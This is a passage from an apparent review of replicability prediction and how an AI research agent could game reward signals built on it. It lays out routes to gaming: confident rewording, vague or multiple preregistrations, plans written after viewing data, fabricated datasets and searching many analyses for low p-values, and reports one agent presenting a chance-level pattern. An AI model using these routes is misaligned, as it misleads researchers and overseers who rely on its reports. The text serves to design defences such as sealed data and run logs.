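Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, applied these methods to 299 studies in psychology and behavioural economics that other teams had tried to replicate, 42% of them successfully. They tested whether a study's text improves predictions based on metadata. The metadata included the field, keywords, authors, citations, type of effect, number of participants, effect size, p-value and statistical power, as well as facts about the replication attempt, such as whether the original authors had advised the team.

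They trained word embeddings on 2,420 articles from the same journal issues, then fitted ridge regressions, which are linear models that keep their coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. They trained each model on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%, repeated this 10,000 times with different random splits, and averaged the AUC.

| Text used | Metadata only | Embeddings only | Word lists, readability and story arc only | Everything combined |
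|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study that others tried to replicate | 0.696 | 0.703 | 0.683 | 0.725 |
| The full article | 0.696 | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.716 |
| The abstract (260 studies) | 0.675 | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.666 |

The wording of a study predicted replication about as well as its metadata, a long list of facts about the study. Combining the two raised the AUC by only 0.03, so most of the information in the wording overlapped with the metadata. The combined model beat the metadata model in 70% of 10,000 random splits, a modest advantage. The splits are not independent tests, because they all reuse the same 299 studies. Abstracts added nothing, perhaps because journals prescribe how authors should write them.

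In a harder test, models trained on articles published before 2012 predicted the outcomes of later ones. Adding the study's text raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.82, a much larger gain, though on only about 63 studies. For 99 studies with prediction-market prices, adding the text also raised the correlation between the model's predictions and those prices from 0.51 to 0.61. Herzenstein and colleagues take this as a sign that the traders had responded to the same wording. But the models had already trained on the outcomes of those 99 studies, and the extra features may have just let them fit those outcomes more closely. Because market prices track the outcomes too, a closer fit would also raise the correlation with prices.

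Herzenstein and colleagues tested the wording features together in a regression that drops the least useful ones, and also one at a time alongside the metadata. Studies that replicated used more quantifiers ("each", "more"), number words, words of certainty and present-tense verbs. Studies that failed to replicate used more abstract language, positive emotion words and plural pronouns such as "we" and "they". Their text also followed a story arc more closely, especially in how tension rose and then eased. The researchers describe the language of the replicable studies as detailed and confident, and that of the others as vague and persuasive.

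The evidence for any single feature is much weaker than this description suggests. Apart from the story-arc measures, the paper's two tables of results list 33 text features, and only seven of them reach p < 0.05 when tested one at a time. Number words, the present tense and both sets of plural pronouns miss that threshold. With roughly 60 features tested, about three would reach it by chance. The strongest result, for quantifiers, has p ≈ 0.006, but a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a value below 0.001. The features are informative as a group, but a builder could not safely treat any one of them as a sign of good research.

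It is also unclear what some of the lists measure. "First" is among the most frequent words on both the number list, which goes with success, and the achievement list, which goes with failure. "Positive" counts toward both certainty and positive emotion. The anxiety list mostly picks up words like "aversion" and "pressure", which may reflect a study's topic more than its authors' mood. The certainty list is ambiguous too, because its most frequent words include "all", "completed", "total" and "positive". By those words alone, "All 120 participants completed the task" and "The total effect was positive in all key respects" both score one third for certainty, although the first can be checked against the data and the second conveys little more than a confident tone.

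### Do writers reveal their own doubts?

Herzenstein and colleagues think wording predicts replication because authors have a sense of how solid their findings are and show it in their writing, whether or not they mean to. Uzzi had made much the same conjecture about his own model. Munafo (2025), in *Predicting replicability*, finds the explanation plausible because authors are the most likely to know.

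The word lists, readability and story-arc measures improved on the metadata more often when the researchers took them from the study in question than from the whole article. This is some evidence for the explanation, because authors may trust some of their studies more than others.

The paper also compares studies within six articles that each contained at least one study that replicated and one that did not. This holds the authors, the journal and much of the topic constant. Of 62 text features, 26 differed by more than 0.3 standard deviations, and 20 of those differed in the same direction as in the main analysis. The paper calls the comparison cursory and doesn't test it formally. With only six pairs, a feature unrelated to replication has roughly an even chance of differing by that much, so 26 out of 62 is no more than we'd expect from luck. The agreement in direction is more suggestive,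 but many of the features count the same words, and the six articles also contributed to the main analysis.

Even if the differences in wording are real, the authors may have been responding to their statistical results rather than to intuition. In the same six articles, the studies that replicated had lower p-values and larger effects, and anyone who saw those results might have written about them more confidently. The main analysis controls for the reported statistics, so these can't easily explain the whole pattern, but they do make the six-article comparison weaker evidence that the authors had private knowledge.

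Prose can reveal private knowledge only if the writer knows something about the study that the reported numbers leave out and lets it affect the wording. A researcher may remember a failed pilot or an awkward choice between two analyses. A language model given only a table of final results has no such memory, so it would write up a fluke and a solid finding in the same way if their numbers matched.

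If an agent ran the study itself, its working record may include the failed analyses, which could make its first draft more cautious. This is conjecture, since Herzenstein and colleagues analysed studies by human researchers. But even if the agent's drafts did reveal weak evidence at first, training on a score that favours confident prose would gradually remove the signs. Herzenstein and colleagues warn that the pattern may also change among human authors once they hear about it, and recommend recalibrating the model as new replications appear.

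Rewriting by a language model also changes what a paper's wording indicates. Baumann and colleagues found that it added hedging words such as "may" and emphatic words such as "strong". Both words are on lists that Herzenstein and colleagues associate with failure to replicate, but here the rewriting added them regardless of the strength of the evidence. The abstracts and introductions of the 60 rewritten papers also became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.497 to 0.529. As the differences between papers shrink, a predictor has less variation in style to learn from.

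### When a score correlates with style

Herzenstein and colleagues used linear models, so they could read the weights. Those weights show, without an experiment, that adding words from a positively weighted list raises the score. The model that Wu and colleagues built is harder to inspect because it combines a random forest with word counts and embeddings, so when Mottelson and Kontogiorgos rebuilt it, they compared its scores with measurements of style.

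Of the 388 training entries, 37 were duplicates, and three papers had conflicting labels because one replication had succeeded and another had failed. Duplicates can inflate a model's accuracy if the same paper is in both the training set and the test set, since the model may match the text to its training copy. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos retuned the model when they removed the duplicates, so the effect of the duplicates alone is unknown.

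Mottelson and Kontogiorgos then measured 220 linguistic features in 100 papers. At the usual 5% threshold, 75 of the features correlated with the rebuilt model's scores, where about 11 would do so by chance. Five remained significant after correction for the number of tests. One was the number of named entities, such as people, places and organizations, which correlated at −0.45 with the score. They conclude that the model learns from language style, and that style has no causal role in replication.

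The conclusion is plausible, but the correlations do not establish it. The model's only input is text, so something in the text must determine the score, but a feature that correlates with the score may only accompany what the model uses. Suppose that one subfield replicates poorly and its papers also mention many people and places. A model could identify the subfield from its technical vocabulary and give its papers low scores. Those scores would correlate with named entities, but deleting the names would not change the scores. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos raise a version of this problem, noting that subfields in these data depend largely on the journal and that each journal has its own prestige, language style and restrictions on text.

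A study's design can also influence its wording. Scores from the cleaned-up model correlated with sample size at 0.44, even though Wu and colleagues had removed such details from the training text. Large studies probably use different vocabulary from small ones, so a correlation with the number of nouns might partly reflect the study's design. The only way to separate these explanations is to change a paper's style but not its content, then score both versions.

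### Language models as judges of research

Recent work on this question mostly concerns large language models that read a paper and rate its quality. These models differ from the predictors above, but they are natural candidates for a reward model, and the Center for Open Science allowed teams to use them in its replicability challenge.

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compares ChatGPT's ratings with expert ratings for 99,277 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework. Three versions of ChatGPT rated each article from its title and abstract. The official scores for individual articles no longer exist, so each article's expert rating was the average for the department that submitted it. Kousha and Thelwall correlated both sets of ratings with the length and complexity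 of the abstracts.

ChatGPT tended to give higher ratings to abstracts that were harder to read in 23 of the 34 fields, while experts did so in only nine. In six fields, including education and politics, experts tended to rate harder abstracts lower. Abstract length had no consistent effect. ChatGPT rated longer abstracts higher in 22 fields and shorter ones higher in seven, including clinical medicine.

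Department averages are a crude substitute for individual ratings and probably weaken the expert correlations. However, Kousha and Thelwall also had individual ratings for six fields in health and the life sciences. Thelwall had rated 500 articles in each field himself, and the same difference appeared there. In clinical medicine, for example, the correlation with reading difficulty was 0.33 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for Thelwall.

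Kousha and Thelwall note that they did not test cause and effect. Difficult abstracts may come from more technical studies, and ChatGPT may favour those for other reasons. They suspect that ChatGPT responds to complexity itself, possibly because it learned to associate plain writing with weak manuscripts, and they worry that authors could exploit this. Their data are correlational, like the results for nouns and named entities, so they can't settle the matter.

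### Rewriting papers and keeping the results

Several teams have now tested these correlations experimentally. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a language model polished papers by human authors one paragraph at a time, changing the phrasing but preserving the content. Ratings from language-model reviewers rose significantly as the model polished more of each paper.

Baumann and colleagues tested a single automatic rewrite, with no new experiments, on 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They combined four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, and the average rating rose by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Some of the rewrites added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so not all of the increase is an effect of style. This is worse for a reward model than a cosmetic change, because the score rose as the paper became less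 accurate.

Language models also give different ratings to the same text, which makes small gains easy to misread. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) measured this variation while testing superficial edits to 984 computational linguistics papers. Over ten rounds, the same model reviewed each paper and edited it in response, under instructions to make only superficial changes. By the end, 36% of the papers had a higher rating and 22% a lower one. When the model rated the unedited papers again, 27% went up and 28% went down. Editing therefore raised scores on average, but by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and much of the movement in individual ratings was noise. Instructions adapted from those of Baumann and colleagues, with the parts that might invite deeper changes removed, had no significant effect.

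Hatzel and colleagues are unsure whether even the successful edits count as gaming, because many of them clarified or reorganized the text, and a clearer paper may deserve a better review. But replicability is a narrower standard than quality, and explaining a chance result more clearly does not make it more likely to appear in a new sample.

The most closely controlled experiment is in *Style over Substance?* by Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026). They took 504 ICLR papers, half of them accepted, and produced versions of each that differed in one aspect of style. One pair differed in how confident the writing sounded, and another in whether the English resembled a native or a non-native speaker's. Six language models then reviewed every version separately.

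Native or non-native phrasing made almost no difference to the ratings, but all six models rated the confident version of a paper higher more often than the cautious version, by ratios between 1.3 to 1 and 7 to 1. The largest ratio was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated the confident version higher for 40% of the papers, the cautious version higher for 6%, and the two equally for the rest. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 3% only in their cautious version. Reviews of the confident versions also tended to be more favourable about the methodology and theory, although the methods and results were meant to be identical.

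Most of this difference came from a penalty for caution. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions lower than the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. This may be because the original papers were already fairly confident, with 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones. An agent that already writes like a typical author might therefore gain little by sounding more certain, but could lose a lot by expressing much more doubt, even if the doubt is justified.

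The experiment can't completely separate tone from content, because hedges can change what a sentence claims. "The treatment may improve memory" is a weaker claim than "The treatment improves memory", and a reviewer could reasonably treat them differently. The cautious rewrites scored lowest on an automated test of factual consistency with the originals, at 0.895 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. Removing the hedges and emphatic words raised the cautious versions' score to 0.935, so the hedging itself caused some of the apparent loss of consistency. Small changes in meaning may account for the rest.

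Confident wording also helped rejected papers with five of the six reviewers. A reward that treats confidence as a sign of quality would therefore let weak papers gain an advantage without new evidence. It would also teach an agent to leave out caveats, even though a caveat may be the most accurate sentence in a paper about a doubtful finding.

These four experiments measured ratings of quality, so they do not show how much rewriting would raise a predicted chance of replication. A predictor trained on replication outcomes might be swayed by different wording, or be swayed less. But the experiments do show that language models judging research can give different scores to papers that report the same results. Builders should assume a replicability predictor can do the same until a similar test shows otherwise.

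### Tone and reporting content

A predictor that used none of the text would lose useful information, because the text also describes what the researchers did. Suppose a paper reports that the team recruited 240 people, excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, and analysed the remaining 212. Anyone with the data can apply that rule and count who is left. If 190 are left, the paper is wrong or incomplete. A sentence that calls the effect clear and robust can't be checked in this way. An exact account of the procedure also lets a replication team apply the same rule to its own sample without having to guess how the original study worked.

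Word counts blur this distinction because a paragraph that merely sounds precise could contain numbers and quantifying words, just as the exclusion rule does. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that reviewers of vague manuscripts ask for an explanation of when the results hold and why. A human author has to supply that information to answer properly, but an agent rewarded for quantifiers could add them without supplying it.

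Writing style is also linked to good practice in computer science. In *Navigating the Landscape of Reproducible Research*, Akella, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2024) studied 2,659 papers from the Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose code and data pass a review or whose results someone has reproduced. Readability and variety of vocabulary correlated strongly with the highest levels of a scale based on those badges. The finding concerns reproduction, not replication. Teams who prepare their code carefully may also write differently, and if that explains the correlation, an agent could copy the writing without preparing any code.

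A builder who wants to reward what a paper reports could score it on specific questions instead of a general impression. Does the paper include an exclusion rule? Does applying that rule to the data leave the reported number of participants? Does the code follow the procedure described in the paper? Rewording the paper would not change the answers unless it also changed the paper's claims. A builder who still wanted to score the prose could rewrite every paper in the same way first, which would at least reduce differences in tone.

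The questions about data and code matter because an agent can invent details as easily as it can change wording. Hatzel and colleagues also tested instructions that allowed the editing model to fabricate evidence. The model mostly added to the methods description, and the average gain was smaller than with superficial edits. They suggest that the additions may have contradicted other parts of the paper, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing much. Neither would be a dependable safeguard, since training could teach an agent to keep its inventions consistent. A detailed account of a fictitious experiment would still score well with a predictor that uses only the paper's text.

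A true statement can also leave out what a reader most needs to know. An agent might try ten exclusion rules, keep the one that gives the lowest p-value, and describe it accurately without mentioning the other nine. A reader could confirm the rule and the number of participants from the data, but only a record from before the analysis could show when the agent chose the rule.

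## Preregistration, open code and open data

To preregister a study, researchers write down their hypotheses, measurements and planned analysis before seeing the data, and submit the document to a registry that dates it. Sharing open data and open code means posting the dataset behind a paper and the programs that produced its results where other people can use them. A replicability predictor could treat any of these practices as a cue, most easily by searching the paper for a registry link, a data statement or a badge. An agent can add a link or a statement with one line of text, so the cue's value depends on what else the predictor's builder checks.

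### How each practice could improve a claim

Preregistration limits how many chances a researcher has to find an effect that isn't there. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. With one planned analysis per hypothesis, they detect a true effect 80% of the time and get a false positive for 5% of the false hypotheses. That gives 16 true findings and 4 false ones, so 80% of their findings are real. If they instead try ten independent analyses of each hypothesis and report any significant result, they find all 20 true effects but also get false positives for about 32 of the 80 false hypotheses, so only 38% of their findings are real. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the harm in practice would be smaller.

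Scoggins and Robertson explain in *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* (2024) that a p-value has its usual meaning only if readers know how many tests the researchers ran. Readers can learn this from a preregistered plan if the researchers follow it and report everything in it.

Some researchers register little more than the fact that a study will take place. A pre-analysis plan also lists the hypotheses, outcomes, data-cleaning rules and statistical models. Before anyone knows the results of a Registered Report, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish the study, so the authors have less to gain from a significant result.

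After an analysis is finished, open data and code let other people find coding errors, try different statistical models or discover that someone invented the data. Scoggins and Robertson cite two prominent cases of falsification, one in political science and one in psychology, that investigators exposed using the original data. But if nobody opens the files, sharing them makes the claim more reliable only to the extent that the prospect of scrutiny made the researchers more careful.

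### Signs without the practice

The journal *Cognition* began requiring authors to share their data, which allows a test of how often a data statement leads to usable data. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2018) found that 25% of articles had a statement that data were available before the policy, and 78% had one after it. Of the articles with a statement, 22% had data that looked reusable before the policy and 62% after it. The policy therefore made these statements more common and more reliable, but a predictor that relied on them would still have been wrong about 51 of the 136 later articles that had one.

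The team then tried to reproduce 1,324 numbers from 35 articles with reusable data. All but 64 came within 10% of the published value, and the discrepancies did not clearly undermine any conclusions. However, 11 of the 22 articles that reproduced fully needed the original authors' help. *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025), a review of this literature, reports similar results for articles with open-data badges, and much higher reproducibility when authors shared code as well as data.

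Scoggins and Robertson had to use software to distinguish papers that followed these practices from papers that only showed signs of them, across 93,931 articles in political science and international relations. For many of the papers that linked to a repository, they downloaded the list of deposited files and checked that it contained more than PDFs and Word documents. A predictor could run the same check. They estimate that 21% of papers using statistical inference had open data and 5% of experiments were preregistered.

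Such low rates also limit what a predictor can learn about preregistration. Scoggins and Robertson cite a sample of 250 psychology papers from 2014 to 2017, of which 3% were preregistered. At that rate, a training set of 388 papers, the number Wu and colleagues used, would contain about 12 preregistered papers. The researchers who preregistered were early volunteers and may have been unusually careful in other ways. An agent rewarded for preregistration would add it to every paper, whether or not the study was careful.

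### Preregistration and p-hacking

In the largest study of preregistration in economics, registering a trial made little difference to p-hacking or publication bias unless the researchers also filed a preanalysis plan. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. According to a 2022 working paper by Brodeur and colleagues, the statistics came from 314 articles published between 2018 and 2021, and the team counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended.

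One of their methods, the caliper test, compares results just above the threshold for statistical significance with those just below it. If researchers adjust their analyses until they cross the threshold, too many results will fall just above it. Among these results, the share above the threshold was less than two percentage points lower for preregistered trials, a difference that chance could easily explain. Another method estimates how much more likely journals are to publish a significant result than a non-significant one. The ratio was 1.65 for preregistered trials and 1.67 for the rest.

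Among preregistered trials, those with a pre-analysis plan did better. Their share of results just above the significance threshold was about ten percentage points lower than in trials without a plan, and this difference was statistically significant in four of the five estimates. The publication ratio was 1.38 with a plan and 2.09 without. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that a registration alone often contains too little detail to constrain what researchers do once they have the data.

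The comparison is observational because authors chose whether to write a plan, and those who did may have been less inclined to p-hack anyway. Trials in the top five journals were 25 percentage points more likely to be preregistered than trials in other journals, while single-author papers were less likely to be. The caliper tests adjust for the journal and several author characteristics, but not for conscientiousness. The study measured signs of p-hacking and publication bias, but no one reran the trials to see whether those with plans replicated more often.

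An agent can also easily meet Brodeur and colleagues' definition of a complete plan. They counted a plan as complete if the researchers had attached some form of write-up to the registration before the trial ended, and they did not grade its contents. This worked reasonably well for economists, probably because few people would bother to write a long plan that committed them to nothing, but an agent could generate one in seconds. Human plans vary too, and Brodeur and colleagues cite Ofosu and Posner, who analyzed 195 plans and argued that they were not comprehensive enough to do their job.

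Registered Reports are associated with a much larger difference. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports with the first in each of 152 randomly selected standard psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues say less publication bias and fewer false positives could plausibly explain the gap. But some authors may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. The study doesn't show whether positive results in Registered Reports replicate more often.

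The 44% figure creates a practical problem for a reward. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), SCORE's main replication study, tested 274 claims of positive results. A predictor trained only on such claims can't learn from them how to score an honest null result. If null results get no reward, an agent that follows its plans could go unrewarded on more than half of its studies, which would give it a strong incentive to get around those plans. A builder who requires preregistration should therefore reward a well-run study even when its result is null.

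### The four-laboratory study and its retraction

Protzko and colleagues appeared to provide more direct evidence in 2023, with *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*. Four laboratories had committed to large samples, preregistration and open materials, and spent six years replicating one another's new findings. According to the Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working*, the replications of 16 findings produced effects averaging 97% of the size in the original laboratory's confirmatory test. Earlier replication projects had averaged about 50%. Protzko and colleagues reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, according to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023).

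Even if these figures are right, the design could not show what caused them. All four laboratories adopted the full set of practices, which left no comparison group and no way to separate the effect of preregistration from that of large samples. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer pointed out the lack of a comparison group in a critique later published as *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*. They also found that the analyses of replicability were not preregistered, despite the paper's claim that they were.

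The paper stated that all its analyses were preregistered, and gave a link. A computer scientist who blogs as Jessica followed it and, in *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), reports finding two plans, from 2018 and 2019. Neither appeared to describe the main analysis. One covered an analysis that ended up in the appendix, and the other covered exploratory analyses that were not in the paper.

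The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which cites the missing preregistration, the selection of outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data", and incomplete reporting. She had publicly criticized the paper before the journal asked her to review it for the investigation, so her wider commentary is not neutral, but the notice is clear.

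The retraction means that the study can't justify rewarding those practices, but it doesn't show that the 16 findings were false or that the practices don't work. The case also shows that a registry link proves little. The paper's link led to real plans that predated the paper, and its authors included some of the best-known advocates of preregistration. A predictor that searched for a registry link would have given the paper full credit.

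### Open materials and reproduction

It is easier to show that open materials help reproduction than that they help replication. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers from SCORE's sample. They obtained author-provided data for about a quarter of the papers and could rebuild the datasets for some others from the original sources. The published abstract reports that, of 143 papers assessed, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately, meaning within 15% of the original effects or 0.05 of the original p-values. The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly, shows how these rates depended on the materials.

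| Materials available | Papers (weighted by claims) | Reproduced precisely | Reproduced at least approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| Authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Source data only | 40 | 11% | 38% |

These differences don't all come from errors in the original papers. A team that must rebuild a dataset and write its own code can make mistakes or misread a vague description. Authors who share code may also have kept better records.

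SCORE also found higher reproducibility in journals that required data sharing. A requirement reduces self-selection by authors, but journals that have one may also differ in field and editorial standards. Authors' data were available for 54% of political science papers and 39% of economics papers, compared with about 15% of papers in the other disciplines combined, and papers in those two fields also reproduced more often. The finding is therefore good evidence that papers with available data reproduce more often, but weaker evidence that the requirement improved them.

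A result that passes the check may still not hold under another reasonable analysis. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) reports that 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction under robustness checks. Robustness did not correlate with data availability. The comparison probably leaves out the least open papers, since reanalysis requires some data, but it gives no reason to reward data availability as a sign of robust results.

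### Automated reproduction

Language models have made reanalysis much less expensive. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent the claims, papers and data from 180 SCORE studies. The agent had to write and run its own code. It had no access to the original code and was told not to copy reported statistics. The team ran it five times per study, with a limit of $5 per run, so each study cost at most $25 in model fees. An earlier project needed 507 human analysts and several years to reanalyse 100 studies.

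The main model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced no usable effect size for 11 studies. For the other 169, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time. Its effect size, measured in Cohen's d (the difference between groups in standard deviations), came within 0.05 of the original in only 24% of those studies and within 0.20 in half. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 gave broadly similar results. Where the original data were unavailable, data from replication attempts were used instead. The original results were recovered less often for those studies, as one would expect if the original effects were inflated.

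Human analysts had already reanalysed 84 of the studies, and the model produced usable estimates for 82 of these. It reached the original conclusion in 95% of them, compared with 83% for the humans, and came within 0.05 of the original effect size in 40%, compared with 28%. Holtdirk and colleagues do not conclude that the model was more accurate, because the human analysts could choose any defensible method, while the model may have stayed closer to the paper. Its estimates correlated at 0.46 with the original effects but at only 0.11 with the humans' estimates. The model may also have seen some of the papers in training, although tests found no sign of direct copying. An automated checker that favours the published answer could be too lenient.

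The model did almost as well without a description of the method. It recovered the effect size within 0.05 in 24% of studies with the full paper, 24% with the methods section removed, and 22% with only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the claim and the structure of the dataset largely determined the model's choices. Reanalysis from scratch is therefore a poor test of whether a paper accurately describes what its authors did. A builder can test this by running the submitted code and comparing it with the written method.

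Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design that hid the numbers agents had to recover. The agents tried to rebuild analyses from 48 social science papers that people had already verified as reproducible, and the strongest models largely succeeded. Hiding the results would also make sense when one agent checks another's paper, because the checker then can't copy them.

However good these tools become, they only work with the data they receive. Suppose an agent measures 20 unrelated outcomes, none of which its treatment affects. It has a 64% chance of getting at least one result below p = 0.05. If it reports only that result and posts only the matching data and code, every rerun will give the same p-value, and an independent analyst with the same file would probably agree with the false conclusion. Posting all 20 outcomes would at least let a reader ask about the other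 19.

Holtdirk and colleagues warn that authors might optimize papers to pass automated screens, and that the same tools make it easier to search many analyses for a desired result. Automated reproduction is practical to run on every paper an agent writes, and it can catch wrong numbers and broken code. A builder should withhold reward when a paper fails, but shouldn't treat a pass as evidence that the finding will replicate.

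### How an agent could earn the signs

An agent could pass a simple check for preregistration in several ways without limiting its analysis. It could write a vague plan, promising to examine "wellbeing" with "appropriate controls", which would fit almost any analysis it later chose. It could also register 20 precise plans, each naming a different outcome, and cite whichever one succeeded. That plan would have a genuine date and match the paper, but the chance of a false positive would be the same as with no plan.

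An AI agent could explore the data first and write the plan afterward. A registry records when a plan was submitted, but not whether its author had already looked at the data. Human researchers collecting new data face a natural barrier, since they can't analyse the results of an experiment that hasn't happened. An agent that downloads an existing dataset doesn't face this barrier, and one that runs simulations can produce results in minutes, register a plan, then run the same simulation again.

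Open materials have similar weaknesses. The agent could omit the participants or outcomes that spoiled the result, or invent the whole dataset. Invented data might reproduce more reliably than real data, since the agent can generate a file that matches its code. The main risk to the agent is whatever penalty the training environment imposes when it detects the fabrication.

### Sealed data, outside timestamps and run logs

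An agent's builder controls its working environment far more closely than a journal controls a scientist's, so the builder can verify things that human registries mostly take on trust. The case for the safeguards below is based on how preregistration succeeds and fails among people, not on tests with trained agents.

The environment can withhold the data until the agent has submitted a plan. Until then, the agent gets a description of the variables and some artificial rows in the same format, so it can write and debug its code. If the research needs exploration, the environment can release half the data and withhold the other half for the final test. A chance pattern in the first half will usually disappear in the second, but a flaw that affects both halves, such as a misleading survey question, will remain.

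Sealing won't work if the agent already knows the results. Holtdirk and colleagues tested for this by giving the model a paper's reference and claim, but not the data, and asking for the effect size. A builder could run a similar test on each dataset and exclude any whose results the agent can guess too accurately.

The environment should also date the plans, store them where the agent can't edit them, and list every plan the agent has filed. Anyone reading the successful plan would then see the 19 that failed. The reward could be averaged over all the plans, so that filing more would not give the agent more chances to win.

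A run log would record every program run on the data, along with its output. If an agent tried ten exclusion rules, all ten would be in the log, even if only one appeared in the paper. The log is complete only if the data can't leave the logged environment. When the agent collects its own data, logging has to start at collection, with the survey platform or simulator writing records directly to storage that the agent can't alter. Otherwise the agent could analyze an invented dataset and still have an accurate log of the analysis.

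The plan is easiest to compare with the paper if it is a program. The environment can unseal the data, run the program and insert the results in the paper, then check that the paper reports every planned analysis and that its main claim is about the planned outcome. If the plan is in prose, a language model would have to judge whether it matches the paper, and the agent could try to influence that judgment through wording. Plans sometimes need to change. Brodeur and colleagues give the examples of participants dropping out and few people taking up a treatment. An agent should be able to report a justified change, but the environment should label the new analysis exploratory and withhold the confirmatory reward for it.

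Reinforcement learning creates a further leak that human registries don't face. Training usually involves many attempts at similar tasks. Holtdirk and colleagues started each run in a fresh environment, so no files passed from one run to the next. But if training rewards successful attempts on a dataset, it changes the agent's parameters to make similar attempts more likely. After enough attempts, the agent could propose the hypothesis that happens to succeed in that dataset before opening the file. Its plan would predate the analysis in that run, and the log would contain only one test, but the hypothesis would still have been selected across earlier runs. To prevent this, the builder would need to retire each sealed dataset after a few uses or test the final claim on data that has never contributed to a reward.

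## Reported p-values and effect sizes

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true effect were zero. Replicability predictors rely heavily on p-values. In Altmejd and colleagues' random forest, most of the predictive accuracy came from the original study's p-value and effect size. Rewriting a paper changes neither number, so to improve them, an agent that doesn't invent results has to collect more data or search the existing data for a lower p-value. Searching doesn't make the finding more likely to replicate.

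### Why a low p-value predicts replication

For most common tests, the p-value is a translation of a z-score, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of its chance error). A two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a z-score of 1.96, and larger z-scores give smaller p-values. Suppose a team fixed its analysis in advance, and a second team repeats the study with the same number of participants. If the original estimate was exactly right, the replication's z-score will vary around the original one with a standard deviation of 1. The replication succeeds if its z-score exceeds 1.96, which has a probability of about

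P(success) ≈ Φ(z − 1.96)

where z is the original z-score and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An original p-value of 0.05 gives Φ(0), or 50%, because the replication is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it. A p-value of 0.01 gives 73%, and 0.001 gives 91%.

These figures are slightly too high because the original estimate also contains chance error. If we know nothing else about the effect, the errors of the two studies combine and the formula becomes Φ((z − 1.96)/√2), which gives 67% at p = 0.01 and 83% at p = 0.001. Both versions of the formula assume the original estimate is unbiased, meaning it is no more likely to be too high than too low.

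Post-hoc power, another of the top features in the random forest, is the power a study would have if its observed effect were the true one. That is Φ(z − 1.96) again, so post-hoc power is the p-value on a different scale. The effect size is also closely related, since the p-value can be calculated from the effect size and the sample size. A correlation of 0.25 has a p-value of about 0.012 among 100 people and about 0.0004 among 200.

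These features therefore give a predictor less evidence than the same number of independent features would, and an agent that searches for a lower p-value usually improves all of them. A score that omits the p-value but keeps the effect size and sample size still contains most of the p-value's information.

### How search breaks the link

If the true effect is zero and the test is sound, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so 5% of analyses give a p-value below 0.05. An agent that runs k independent analyses of such data has a probability of 1 − 0.95^k of getting at least one p-value that low, which is 51% for 14 analyses. For a p-value below 0.001, the probability is 1 − 0.999^k, and the agent needs nearly 700 analyses to reach 50%.

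| p-value | Chance of replication if the team planned the analysis | Independent analyses of null data that give an even chance of a p-value this low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 73% | 69 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 139 |
| 0.001 | 91% | 693 |

With a stricter p-value threshold, an agent has to try more models to find a result that passes, but the extra computation can be cheap. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents fit 100 statistical models per run, and a run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Seven such runs would cover 700 models for less than $12. Models fitted to the same data overlap, so these would amount to fewer than 700 independent attempts, but an agent can also add outcomes and subgroups, or simulate new data and start again.

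A predictor that doesn't account for an agent's search through many tests will badly overestimate the chance of replication. If an agent runs 100 independent tests on null data and reports only the lowest p-value, that value will be below 0.007 about half the time. Taken at face value, a p-value of 0.007 implies a 77% chance of replication, but the true chance is 2.5%, the rate at which null data give a significant result in the original direction.

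In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a real behavioural dataset on 100 people and asking it for interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables, then reported that people with more education had fewer monthly leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019 and a clear gradient across education levels. The relationship may be real, but about one comparison in 53 gives a p-value that low by chance alone, and a dataset needs only 11 variables to have 55 pairs.

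### Why selected effects are too large

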